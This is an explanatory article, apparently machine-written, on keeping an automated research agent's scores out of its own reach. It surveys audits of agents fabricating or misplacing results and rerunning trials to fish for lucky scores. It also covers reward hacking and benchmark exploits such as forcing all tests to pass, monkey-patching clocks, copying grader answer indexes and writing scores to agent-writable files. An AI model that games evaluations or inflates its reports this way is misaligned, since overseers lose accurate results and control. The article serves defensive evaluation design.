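# Outside measurement and legality checks for automated research agents

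## What it means for the evaluator to own the measurement

An automated research agent is a large language model with tools that proposes experiments, writes the code for them and runs them, with few or no human decisions between experiments. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, define a research agent as a particular language model paired with a scaffold, the program that calls the model repeatedly in search of a solution. Machine learning suits such agents because an experiment in that field is a program and its result is usually a number. If the agent states that number itself, or computes it with code it can rewrite, the number is a self-report. An evaluator-owned measurement comes from code, data and a process that neither the agent nor anything it writes can alter.

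The models in these experiments are programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from arbitrary weights, feeds the model examples from a dataset and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. A script sets the size of the network, the order of the examples, the size of each adjustment and when to stop. This script is the recipe, the part the agent may edit. A better recipe produces a better model in the same computing time, or an equally good one in less.

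A trial consists of one submitted change to the recipe, the hypothesis behind it, the measured outcome and a status. The harness is the software around the recipe that launches trials, enforces limits and records what happened. The evaluator measures each trial and decides its status, partly based on legality checks, which test whether the trial followed the rules of the task (on running time or file size, for instance) regardless of its score.

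Owning the measurement means controlling who can edit the code that produces it. A training script that prints its own accuracy may print the right figure, but the agent edits that script, and any later edit can change what the figure means, whether or not the agent intended it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, keeps the metric outside the recipe because an agent whose recipe reports its own time, accuracy or loss "can improve the row without improving the training run", where the row is the trial's line in the results table.

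### One trial from hypothesis to status

The largest of the Carnegie Mellon runs used Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best language model that fits, with its code, into 16,000,000 bytes. Ten agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 worked in parallel, each instructed to keep to one area, such as architecture or optimization. After the launch, no human chose a proposal, edited a recipe or repaired a failed trial.

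A session begins with a message from the harness containing the best score so far and an extract from the lineage, the shared record of earlier trials, including failures. The agent picks a version to start from, edits train_gpt.py, and runs two quick checks itself, one for syntax errors and one that packs the file and estimates its size. It then calls submit_trial, a tool that requires a one-sentence hypothesis and a prediction of how far and in which direction the score will move.

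From here on the agent only waits. The harness repeats the syntax and size checks. If a trial fails them, the harness records it without using any time on GPUs, the processors used for nearly all training. A trial that passes runs on eight H100s, Nvidia data-center GPUs, for at most 600 seconds of training and 600 seconds of evaluation. A parser outside the recipe reads the log and classifies the run, and the harness appends a row to the record with the score, timing, file size and status. The next agent sees that row in its opening message.

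Trial 587 tested a change to test-time training, in which the model keeps learning during the evaluation, but only from passages that have already been scored. The agent added the z-loss, a penalty on extreme output values, to this stage only. The run scored 1.072431 bits per byte, where lower is better, against 1.0810 for the recipe that opened the search. But the packed file was 2,056 bytes over the cap, so the trial got the status "size_blocked" and could not become the new best. Trial 596 kept the z-loss and made the source code smaller to fit the cap. It came in at 15,995,930 bytes, scored 1.072251 and got the status "keep", which Ning and colleagues reserve for a legal run that beats the previous best.

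So the harness has to record both what each trial scored and whether it was allowed. If it had stored only the score of trial 587, later agents could have built on a recipe that no one could enter in the contest. If it had stored only the rejection, they could not have told a promising idea that was slightly too large from a worthless one. With both on record, an agent could see that the idea was worth keeping and exactly how many bytes it had to save. A trial can also follow every rule without improving on the best score, as most legal trials in the study did.

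### From program search to training recipes

Separate scoring is older than agents that train models. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system built at Google DeepMind for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The user writes a function named "evaluate" that scores candidates. A language model writes programs, the system runs and scores them, and later prompts include the better ones for the model to improve on. The system discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output.

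One of the problems was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three sum to zero modulo 3. The model wrote only a function that gives each vector a priority. A fixed skeleton then added vectors in order of priority and skipped any that would break the rule, so an illegal set could not arise. The score was the number of vectors in the set. FunSearch found a set of 512 in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Its experiments drew on the order of a million samples from the model.

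*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions of 10 to 20 lines to whole files of several hundred, and from evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one ordinary processor to evaluations that run for hours on specialized hardware. Comment markers in the code show which blocks the model may change. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same system as a generator, which mutates the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies. One example in the AlphaEvolve white paper is a training recipe for an image classifier, with the network and settings inside the markers and the "evaluate" function outside them.

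Unlike solutions to the mathematical problems, training results can't be fully checked afterward. Anyone can recheck the 512 vectors without knowing how the program found them. An evaluator can also retest the finished weights for accuracy, but can't reliably tell from them how many seconds the training took. That time has to come from a clock running during the trial, so it matters who controls the clock.

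The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in June 2024, turned this kind of process into a contest. Entrants train a small language model, a reimplementation of OpenAI's GPT-2, on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the shortest time wins. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Zhao and colleagues recount that the community cut the time from 45 minutes to under three by May 2025. Zhao's team turned 19 of the successive records into a test in which an agent receives one record's script and has to match the speedup of the next. The agents of 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. By February 2026, AI systems were contributing records. *Aster* (2026) reports that its system, also called Aster, cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds and was the third AI system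 to add a speedup.

The speedrun also shows why rules need different treatment from scores. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) prints a prompt that gives an agent two goals, a shorter time and a loss further below 3.28. A 0.001 reduction in loss is worth roughly 20 seconds, with credit down to a loss of 3.25. No amount of time saved makes up for breaking the prompt's other conditions. The agent must leave the training and validation data alone, it must not change the code that computes and prints the loss, and the loss must be an average over exactly 10,485,760 tokens (the pieces into which a language model splits text).

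If such a condition exists only as an instruction, it holds only as long as the agent follows it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran Codex and Claude agents on a NanoGPT speedrun in 2026 and intervened around 100 times. Most interventions were checks on what an agent was doing, but staff also stepped in when agents broke the speedrun's rules.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a version of the loop small enough for one GPU. It has three files that matter. The fixed constants, the data preparation and the evaluation function are in prepare.py, which the agent may not edit. The agent can change anything in train.py, which contains the model and the training loop. The human edits program.md, the agent's instructions. Each run trains for five minutes whatever the change, which makes runs on one machine comparable and allows about 12 experiments an hour,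 or about 100 a night. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

The scoring function sits in a file the agent must not touch, but the agent can still affect how the score is reported. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of online notes on the code, explains that train.py calls the evaluation function, prints the result, and enforces the five-minute limit on itself. Nothing technical prevents the agent from deleting the limit or tampering with the evaluation. The notes conclude that the prompt was harness enough, at least for this setup and with Claude as the agent. That may be right about how one model behaved, but the score is still a self-report in the sense defined above, because it reaches the record through code the agent controls.

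Karpathy's design also shows what a task requires before measurement can be taken away from the agent. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) list three conditions behind the design's success: a bounded domain, short evaluation loops and an automatic objective. They argue that all three are weaker in academic research, especially theory, because a result's significance may take years to emerge and no quick score captures it. Training recipes meet all three conditions, and Ning and colleagues chose their tasks accordingly.

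### The tasks of the Carnegie Mellon study

The study used an existing contest, Parameter Golf, which drew more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents. The size cap covers the training code plus the compressed weights, which Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) describe in *Parameter Golf* as the complete artifact. OpenAI's simple reference model scores 1.2244 bits per byte. Ning and colleagues started from a public leaderboard entry with a much better score of 1.0810.

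Bits per byte is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. A model that gave the next token a probability of 1/2 needs one bit for it; at 1/16 it needs four. *MoME* (2026), a paper on language-model design that uses the evaluator from Karpathy's nanochat project, spells out the computation. The evaluator sums −ln p over the tokens that count, leaves out special tokens, converts the total to bits and divides by the length of the same text in bytes:

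bits per byte = (sum of −ln p) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by bytes matters because recipes may split text differently. Suppose one model treats a four-byte word as a single token and gives it probability 1/16, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 1/4. The first model's loss is four bits per token and the second's is two, which makes the second look better. But both have a total loss of four bits over four bytes, so both score 1.0 bits per byte. For comparison, uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte.

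NanoChat-D12 asks for a more capable language model in place of a more compact one. The agent edits the code that trains a 12-layer model with nanochat, a small end-to-end pipeline, and each trial has 90 minutes on eight H100s. The score is CORE, which *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced as an average over 22 language tasks that give a steady signal even for small models. They include common-sense multiple choice, school science questions and Jeopardy clues. Raw accuracies on such tasks do not average sensibly, since guessing alone gets half of all two-option questions right. CORE therefore rescales each task so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1:

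centered accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that answers 40 percent of four-option questions correctly scores 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20, and so does a model that answers 60 percent of two-option questions correctly. CORE is the unweighted mean of the 22 results, and higher is better.

The score in CIFAR-10 Airbench96 is time. The Airbench recipes train a classifier as fast as possible on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) set the form of the rule, which accepts a method only if its mean accuracy over repeated runs reaches the target. In the Carnegie Mellon version, the target is a mean accuracy of 0.96 over ten runs. Without this accuracy requirement, a recipe that stopped immediately and learned nothing would get the best score.

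| Task | Score | Main limits | Trials | Starting recipe | Best legal trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 16,000,000 bytes; 600 s training; 600 s evaluation | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE (higher is better) | 90 minutes | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Training time (lower is better) | Mean accuracy of at least 0.96 | 97 | 26.3560 s | 25.1464 s | −4.59% |

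Each percentage is relative to that task's starting recipe. Of the 1,197 trials in the three runs, 45 received the status "keep": 36 in Parameter Golf, five in NanoChat-D12 and four in CIFAR-10 Airbench96.

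## How often agents report success they did not achieve

The harness in the Carnegie Mellon study does not rely on agents to report their own results. Many other research agents run the experiments, read the output and write the report themselves, and readers have only that report until someone reruns the code. In 2026, several groups compared such reports with the files behind them. The share of an agent's papers that failed ranged from none to all, depending on the agent and on what the checkers tested.

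### Four ways to be wrong

An honest error is a false statement that the agent had some reason to believe. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, traced one in the logs of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The agent planned to run four groups of experiments at two settings, but its launch script listed them at only one. The agent then built its completeness check from that list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

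In selective reporting, the numbers are real, but the agent chooses which ones the reader sees. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 works in four stages and passes summaries of all four to the language model that writes the paper. In one case investigated in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), the submitted program scored 22.79, but the generated paper reported 25.39, the score of a different version of the program.

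Fabrication means reporting a number that no experiment produced. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found that Kimi Code, an agent from Moonshot AI, invented some results and reported scores for comparison methods it had never run.

In reward hacking, an agent reports its score accurately, but the score does not reflect what it was meant to measure. One task in the audit by Meng and colleagues was to arrange a data table so that a language-model server could reuse as much earlier computation as possible. A system called AI-Researcher submitted a program that moved values from one column to another within each row, which raised the measured reuse but ruined the table.

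An evaluator that ran the submitted programs itself would have corrected the Sakana score and ignored Kimi Code's invented ones. This works whether an agent lied or misread a file, because the score doesn't come from the agent. The table program would still have scored high, because the evaluator would have measured the same inflated reuse. Preventing that requires a rule that programs must keep the columns, plus either a legality check that enforces the rule or a tool that detects the tampering.

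Outside scoring catches only part of selective reporting. It prevents an agent from reporting a score that came from other code, but the agent can still submit nearly the same recipe twenty times until one measurement comes out high by chance. Each measurement is correct, but the best one overstates how well the recipe performs. Outside scoring also checks only the score, so it would have missed Fable 5's four missing experiments unless the evaluator had its own list of required runs.

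### Comparing papers with their files

Flawed research is hard to detect from the manuscript alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues on a balanced set of sound and flawed research. Judgments based only on the manuscript were right 53.7 percent of the time, little better than chance, compared with 81.5 percent when the workflow files were included. It also cites an earlier check by Beel and colleagues (2025), who found that five of twelve experiments failed to execute and that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

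Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the files behind papers written by three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent had three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science. In each attempt, it chose an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which produced 39 papers per agent and 117 in total. Two of the researchers together compared every paper with its code, logs and result files. They found mismatches in 5 percent of Codex's papers, 31 percent of Claude Code's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's, or about 2, 12 and 30 papers out of 39.

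They call these mismatches "fabricated results", but the category is wider than fabrication in the sense used here. It also includes papers that describe a component missing from the code or give a setting that differs from the configuration file. Their "fake references" category is also wider, because it includes real works with wrong bibliographic details. They found such references in 8, 36 and 72 percent of the three agents' papers. Under the milder audit rules for *FARS* (2026), a system that generated 166 papers, reviewers note a garbled author name or a difference smaller than rounding but do not treat it as a violation.

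An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files, Claude Code's average was 0.85 points lower.

Meng and colleagues, at Google, tested whether a paper's main score can be reproduced when somebody else runs the code, a question that is narrower and closer to training recipes. They ran five systems three times on each of five optimization problems from computer-systems research, all with the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced 75 papers. They then reran the submitted programs on the official evaluator, leaving out one problem because its score depends partly on the speed of the machine. This left 12 papers per system. They counted a score as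 reproduced if the difference was no more than 1 percent or three standard deviations of the evaluator's own noise, whichever was larger.

| System | Score reproduced | Code broke the task's rules | Method in paper matched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
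| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Two systems share the lowest rate, 42 percent, for different reasons. Four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures came from taking a score from the wrong stage, and in one of those four the paper understated the result. In two more, the program tuned itself only when a particular environment variable was set, so the rerun used untuned defaults. AutoResearchClaw's failures came from programs that needed helper files missing from the submission, an altered copy of one evaluator bundled with the system, and random variation in one task. Readers can't rely on any of these reported scores, though the systems may well have obtained some of them once.

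Meng's team attributes most of AI Scientist-v2's ten rule violations to a poor fit between the system and the benchmark, and sees little adversarial behavior in them. The system's built-in instructions ask for tests across many settings, which led the agent to import the evaluator and build tuning loops around it.

The auditors built ScientistOne, the system with the best figures, and designed it around the standard they used in the audit. Even so, one of its papers described an evolutionary search guided by a language model, when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. All 12 of ScientistOne's tested scores were reproducible, so a paper can report a correct score and still misdescribe how the agent got it.

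*Into the Unknown* had the strictest audit. Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Minnesota and other institutions, asked scientists to propose follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers. Nearly all the scientists had ties to US national laboratories. Nine agents attempted each follow-up study, producing 135 submissions. The instructions required, among other things, that numbers in the agents' papers trace to the logs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then graded every submission four times against a list of integrity conditions, and a submission failed if it broke any one of them.

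By that standard, 114 of the 135 submissions failed. In 90, the paper did not match the code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence; and in 68, the paper claimed work the agent had not done. Many had more than one of these faults. Only three agents had any submissions that passed: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with six, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with four.

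*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports 469 failures among the 2,376 individual conditions in the released judgments, about one in five. Typical failures were a paper that claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and one that claimed ten repeated runs when the agent had made nine. Conditions that check for open cheating, such as hard-coded results, failed about 1 percent of the time. The six agents that had no passes under the all-or-nothing rule still had none when the pass mark was lowered to 90 percent of the conditions.

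The results also depend on the choice of judge, which is a particular concern because GPT-6 Astra graded its own submissions along with the others. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, while the official judge had passed six. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' work cleanest. The ranking of the developers therefore seems to depend less on the judge than the count of 114 does, which a more lenient judge would probably lower.

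The same team also looked at what kind of error lay behind the bad numbers. They labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the right source and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 did exist in the agent's files, but as something else. A standard deviation appeared as a mean, for instance, and a baseline's score as the new method's. In one case a duration of 1.57 seconds from a timing log matched a paper's figure for extra quantum operations. Only six numbers had no source, and an agent may have computed some of those without saving them. (The sample deliberately favored numbers that an automatic checker had already matched, so 53 in 211 is not an error rate. After correction for this, misplaced numbers made up 81 percent of the unsupported ones.)

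Most false numbers in these papers were real numbers in the wrong place, which fits carelessness or selection better than invention. Searching the agent's files for the reported value missed 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers, because the value is usually there. If an evaluator records each score beside the trial that produced it, the agent doesn't have to match scores to trials itself.

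### Claimed gains and measured gains

A search for better training recipes depends on claims that a change improved the score. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined such claims in the logs of 119 existing agent runs on 12 tasks in chip design, further training of language models, and the NanoGPT speedrun. Only 16 to 29 percent of the claimed improvements were real when checked against the logged results. A language model picked out the claims, so the exact range depends somewhat on its reading, although code confirmed that every excerpt it quoted appeared in the logs.

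*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a case from Chen (2025) in which an agent controlled only by its prompt claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of them. Claimed and verified success matched only after Chen built the verification into the system as gates.

The fullest comparison of what agents claimed and what they achieved comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a new method for post-training, the further training of an already trained language model. The test compared each agent's method with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.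 A method scored 100 percent if it improved on the baseline by as much as SDPO did.

Sol reached 35 percent on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and at similar training times the part of the gain that counted was 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents' write-ups made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, both agents repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good, and their transcripts show that both knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved copy of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the agents' mechanisms at length, though these had little effect, and barely credited the existing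 work that the methods came from. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent.

This is selective reporting, and outside scoring alone would not have stopped it, because every one of Fable 5's lucky scores could have come from an evaluator it had no power to change. To expose the reruns, someone needs a complete list of them, including the losing runs, that the agent can't delete entries from.

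GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but never mentioned where the idea came from. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and a score can't show whether an idea is new. InnovationEval has so far used a single target method, so the 15 percent is weak evidence about AI research in general. For anyone who plans to rely on such write-ups, it matters more that both of the original agents inflated their results.

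### Reward hacking that nobody asked for

The paper audits mostly concern reports that disagree with the files. A report can match the files even when the agent has reward hacked, so measuring reward hacking takes a different design. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, ran 17 language models on 38 tasks. Each model had one session per task, limited to 40 steps or one hour. The prompt set a pass mark as the goal and neither invited nor forbade cheating. An evaluator read the full log of each session, with the help of automatic checks that recorded whether the agent had opened a file of hidden answers, changed the grader or hard-coded a result.

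The models produced 105 hacks, and every model hacked at least three tasks. The hack rate was 30.5 percent on 20 open-ended research tasks, where a claim may leave little trace in code, and 2.9 percent on 18 narrow tasks that required a working artifact, such as a fast kernel (a small program written for speed). In one open-ended task, the agent had to certify a model, and every language model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. In others, agents trained on the test labels or exploited a loose rule for combining scores. Huang and colleagues conclude that, within this set of tasks, task structure explained much more of the variation than the choice of language model did.

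The 30.5 percent probably includes some agents that would have obeyed an explicit ban, which the researchers did not test. In the self-certification task especially, agents had no outside evaluator and may have thought they were supposed to grade themselves. Self-grading is still a serious problem for anyone who reads the certificate.

Opportunity seems to play a part in hacking. Huang's team could pinpoint where the hacking began in 51 sessions, and the median starting point was 71 percent of the way through the session. In 27 of these sessions, the hacking followed something the agent had come across, such as exposed test labels or a permissive scoring rule. In the other 24, it began in the agent's own reasoning.

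Training recipes could resemble either group of tasks. Like the output of the narrow tasks, a recipe is a working artifact that someone else can run and measure. But if the recipe also computes and prints its own score, as in Karpathy's *autoresearch*, the agent controls the evidence as well as the recipe, and the setup is more like the tasks with the higher rate.

### What reports are still good for

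Some agents do report accurately. Codex had mismatches in only about two of 39 papers, though this may be partly because it attempted less. It planned the fewest experiments, and Zhang and colleagues judged that 41 percent of its papers rested on too little evidence. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8 percent of the integrity conditions in *Into the Unknown*, by its own grading. Newer models often meet more of these conditions, but not always. Claude Opus 4.8 met 65 percent, Opus 5 met 60 percent, and Opus 5.5 met 90 percent.

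System design also helps. ScientistOne's writing stage tags each number with its source line in the experiment log, and a checker compares the two; 627 of 639 numbers matched to within 5 percent. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) says the developers checked their system's unedited papers against code and results. They found no invented references and no methods that leaked test data, but they did find other errors. Outside machine learning, Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* relays an expert review of three reports by Kosmos, an autonomous research system. Scientists judged 79.4 percent of 102 statements to be supported.

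Agents also report failure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days for each of two open research questions. The agents rejected their own hypotheses after testing them and wrote up the negative results. They reviewed their own papers over dozens of rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. The human experts who graded the papers also rejected them, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, but the agents did not claim success regardless of their results.

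A low rate of false reports is a bigger problem in a long search than in a single paper. Only 36 of the 900 Parameter Golf trials received a "keep". If agents had reported their own scores and 5 percent of the reports had been falsely high, the record would have contained 45 false results, more than the number of real improvements. Later agents would also have been more likely to build on the false results, because they build on whatever scores best.

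The agent's report still contains information that no score can supply. Shi and colleagues point out that actions and results alone do not distinguish a principled test from a random sweep through settings, or show whether the agent understood why an experiment failed. Under their scoring rule, an agent can state a proposition in prose, but only the result of an executed action can support or refute it. The Carnegie Mellon harness divides the work in much the same way, with the agent supplying the hypothesis and prediction and the evaluator supplying the score and status.

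## Putting the measurement out of the agent's reach

A score is out of the agent's reach only if the evaluator controls everything that can change it, which usually includes more than the scoring code. SWE-bench, one of the best-known tests of coding agents, does not fully meet this condition. It gives an agent a description of a real problem in a public software project, applies the agent's patch inside a container (an isolated software environment) and runs the project's tests there. Before the tests start, the benchmark restores the test files it knows about, but it leaves the patch's other files in place, and the test framework loads some kinds of file automatically. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a patch in which one such file changed the reported outcome of every test to a pass. This worked because the evaluator ran genuine tests but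 took their results from a container that the submission could change.

Wang's team, at the University of California, Berkeley, then built BenchJack, a tool that sends a coding agent through a benchmark's code to look for ways of scoring without doing the work. On nine of the ten benchmarks they tested, it got close to full marks without solving a single task. It reported 219 flaws in eight classes. The two classes that most often made a whole benchmark exploitable were poor isolation, where agent and evaluator share an environment, and trust in output that the agent can influence. In the other six, a benchmark ships the answers with the test, runs submitted text as code inside the evaluator, lets a submission give instructions to a language-model judge, matches answers too loosely, has gaps in its scoring logic, or grants permissions that the task doesn't need.

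Patching failed to secure many of these benchmarks. When a coding agent patched them, almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack then searched again and found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. Those four already had features such as strong isolation and structured output, and up to three rounds of patching brought the share below 10 percent in each. Code changes were not enough where the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a new design.

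BenchJack was instructed to find exploits, so its results show what is possible but are little evidence of how often agents cheat. Agents do find such weaknesses unprompted, however. METR, an organization that tests frontier AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tampered with timing or scoring in its tests. Wang and colleagues write that the models' techniques included stack introspection, in which a program examines the code that called it, and monkey-patching, in which it replaces another program's functions in memory. A submission that runs in the same process as its grader could use stack introspection to look for the expected answer and monkey-patching to replace the clock.

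Sakana AI had a related problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing fast GPU kernels. Some of the speedups it reported came from exploiting a flaw in the evaluation code. Measuring a speedup requires both timing the program and checking that its output is still correct. If a program can pass the check without doing the work, it will appear much faster even when the timing is accurate.

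### Drawing the boundary

The first step is to list the files the agent may edit. In the Carnegie Mellon study, agents could edit one file in Parameter Golf (train_gpt.py) and, judging by the logs, edited only one in CIFAR-10 Airbench96 (airbench96.py). In NanoChat-D12 they could edit the script that coordinates the run and a whole copy of the nanochat code. The next step is to trace each number in the results table to the line that prints it, the function that computes it, the data and libraries that function loads, and the clock it reads. If any of these is in an editable file, the agent can change the number.

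Limiting an agent to a short list of editable files may not protect the measurement if one of those files contains the scorer. According to the Parameter Golf documentation, hosted on Mintlify, the scoring function, eval_val(), is in train_gpt.py. An agent allowed to edit only that file can therefore change the scorer too, unless the harness protects the function in some other way.

Another safeguard is to finalize the evaluator before launch. Ning and colleagues set the harness, prompts, background files and ag**roles** before each run and did not change them during the run. For NanoChat-D12, they also prepared the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the training and evaluation data in advance, and trials could not download anything.

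Fixing the evaluator also means using it to measure the unmodified recipe. The developers of the CIFAR-10 recipe reported 27.3000 seconds, but the same code took 26.3560 seconds under the Carnegie Mellon protocol. Had Ning's team used the published time as their baseline, an agent that changed nothing would have appeared to save 3.5 percent, compared with the best recipe's real gain of 4.59 percent. It also helps to run an agent that returns empty answers before launch, as Wang and colleagues recommend in their checklist for benchmark designers. Any task on which this agent scores above zero has a flaw in its scoring.

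The next step is to restrict where the agent can write. In the Carnegie Mellon study, each agent's command line could read any file but write only to that agent's own directory. A filter also refused commands that delete or move files, redirect output to a file, install packages or control other processes. An operating-system sandbox enforced the directory limit, but the harness automatically turned it off on machines that didn't support it, which left the filter as the main barrier. The filter is weaker protection because it has to recognize every harmful command, whereas the sandbox blocks any write outside the directory, whatever the command.

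The recipe, a program the agent wrote, needs its own restrictions because it runs later on a different machine, where limits on the agent's command line do not apply. Ning and colleagues kept the shared record and the logs on a central machine. The harness copied only the agent's working directory to storage that the GPU machines could access, and it copied back only the trial's printed output and its artifact, the packed file of code and weights. A recipe could still print something false, but it had no direct access to the table of results.

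Scoring should run in a separate process from the agent, preferably in a separate container. Wang's checklist recommends that the evaluator copy the artifact out of the agent's environment before inspecting it and use its own copies of the scoring scripts. If the agent and evaluator must share an environment, the operating system should make the evaluator's files read-only for the agent. The evaluator should never run text from the agent as code. AgentBench, one of the ten benchmarks, ran submitted answers as code, so an answer could rewrite the function that compared later answers with the correct ones.

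Parameter Golf makes separation harder because the submission contains the model's code, which has to run during scoring. But the code doesn't need access to the answers in advance. An evaluator could keep the test text in its own process, have the submission output a probability for every possible next token, record those probabilities, and only then reveal the token. Recipes that keep learning during evaluation could still work this way, because they are allowed to learn only from passages already scored. Scoring would be slower, since large amounts of data would have to pass between the processes.

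An agent that can't alter the evaluator can still read the test data unless that data is withheld. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested the two protections separately on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying CIFAR-10 images and judging the sentiment of sentences. A scripted attacker tried to alter the evaluation code and to read test data during training. They ran 120 attempts per setup with each of two language models.

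| Protection | Altered evaluator changed the score | Training read the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every time | Every time |
| Evaluator locked | Never | Every time |
| Test data blocked | Every time | Never |
| Both | Never | Never |

These results follow almost directly from the design, since locking the evaluator doesn't restrict which files the training code opens. They still matter in practice, because a locked evaluator will give a high score to a model that has memorized the test answers, and withholding the answers doesn't help if the agent can change the line that reports accuracy.

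Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents whose prompts asked for a better score and didn't mention cheating. These agents tried to change the evaluator in about half of their episodes and never read the test data during training. The first figure includes any edit to the evaluation script, and both language models were small and weak by current standards, so neither figure is a good guide to what current agents do. The effect of protection on running time is probably a better guide. Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by roughly 25 to 31 percent with these agents. With an agent that made no edits, both protections together added only about 2 percent.

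Answers can leak from places that people don't usually think of as test data. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, reportedly solved 81.4 percent of SWE-bench, but according to an issue cited by Wang and colleagues, it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the project's version history. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which o3 had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log. It listed the files in its workspace, found an index that the grader kept there, and copied the answers from it. When Thaman removed the index, the same agent solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, simple protections of this kind cut the exploit rate from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing the agents' success at the tasks.

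The Carnegie Mellon sandbox let its agents read any file rather than withholding data in this way. It hid the record of results from them only in a separate experiment on what happens when agents can't see earlier trials.

Finally, only the evaluator should be able to write the result. FrontierSWE, another benchmark in Wang's audit, read the final score from a file in a directory that the agent could write to, so the agent could put a winning score there before the evaluator started. The Carnegie Mellon harness avoids this by having its own parser write each row of the record. Such a parser also needs a safe default for when grading fails. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, returned no score when its grading function crashed, and later code did not treat the missing score as a failure, so a submission could avoid failing by making the grader crash. Thaman's grader gives no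 credit when grading crashes.

### How strong is the source of a number?

Two equal scores can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on where they come from. From weakest to strongest, the possible sources are:

1. **The agent's text.** The agent can misread the result, choose a different one or make it up.
2. **The recipe's log, read by a protected parser.** The agent can no longer misquote the log, but its recipe still decides what the log says.
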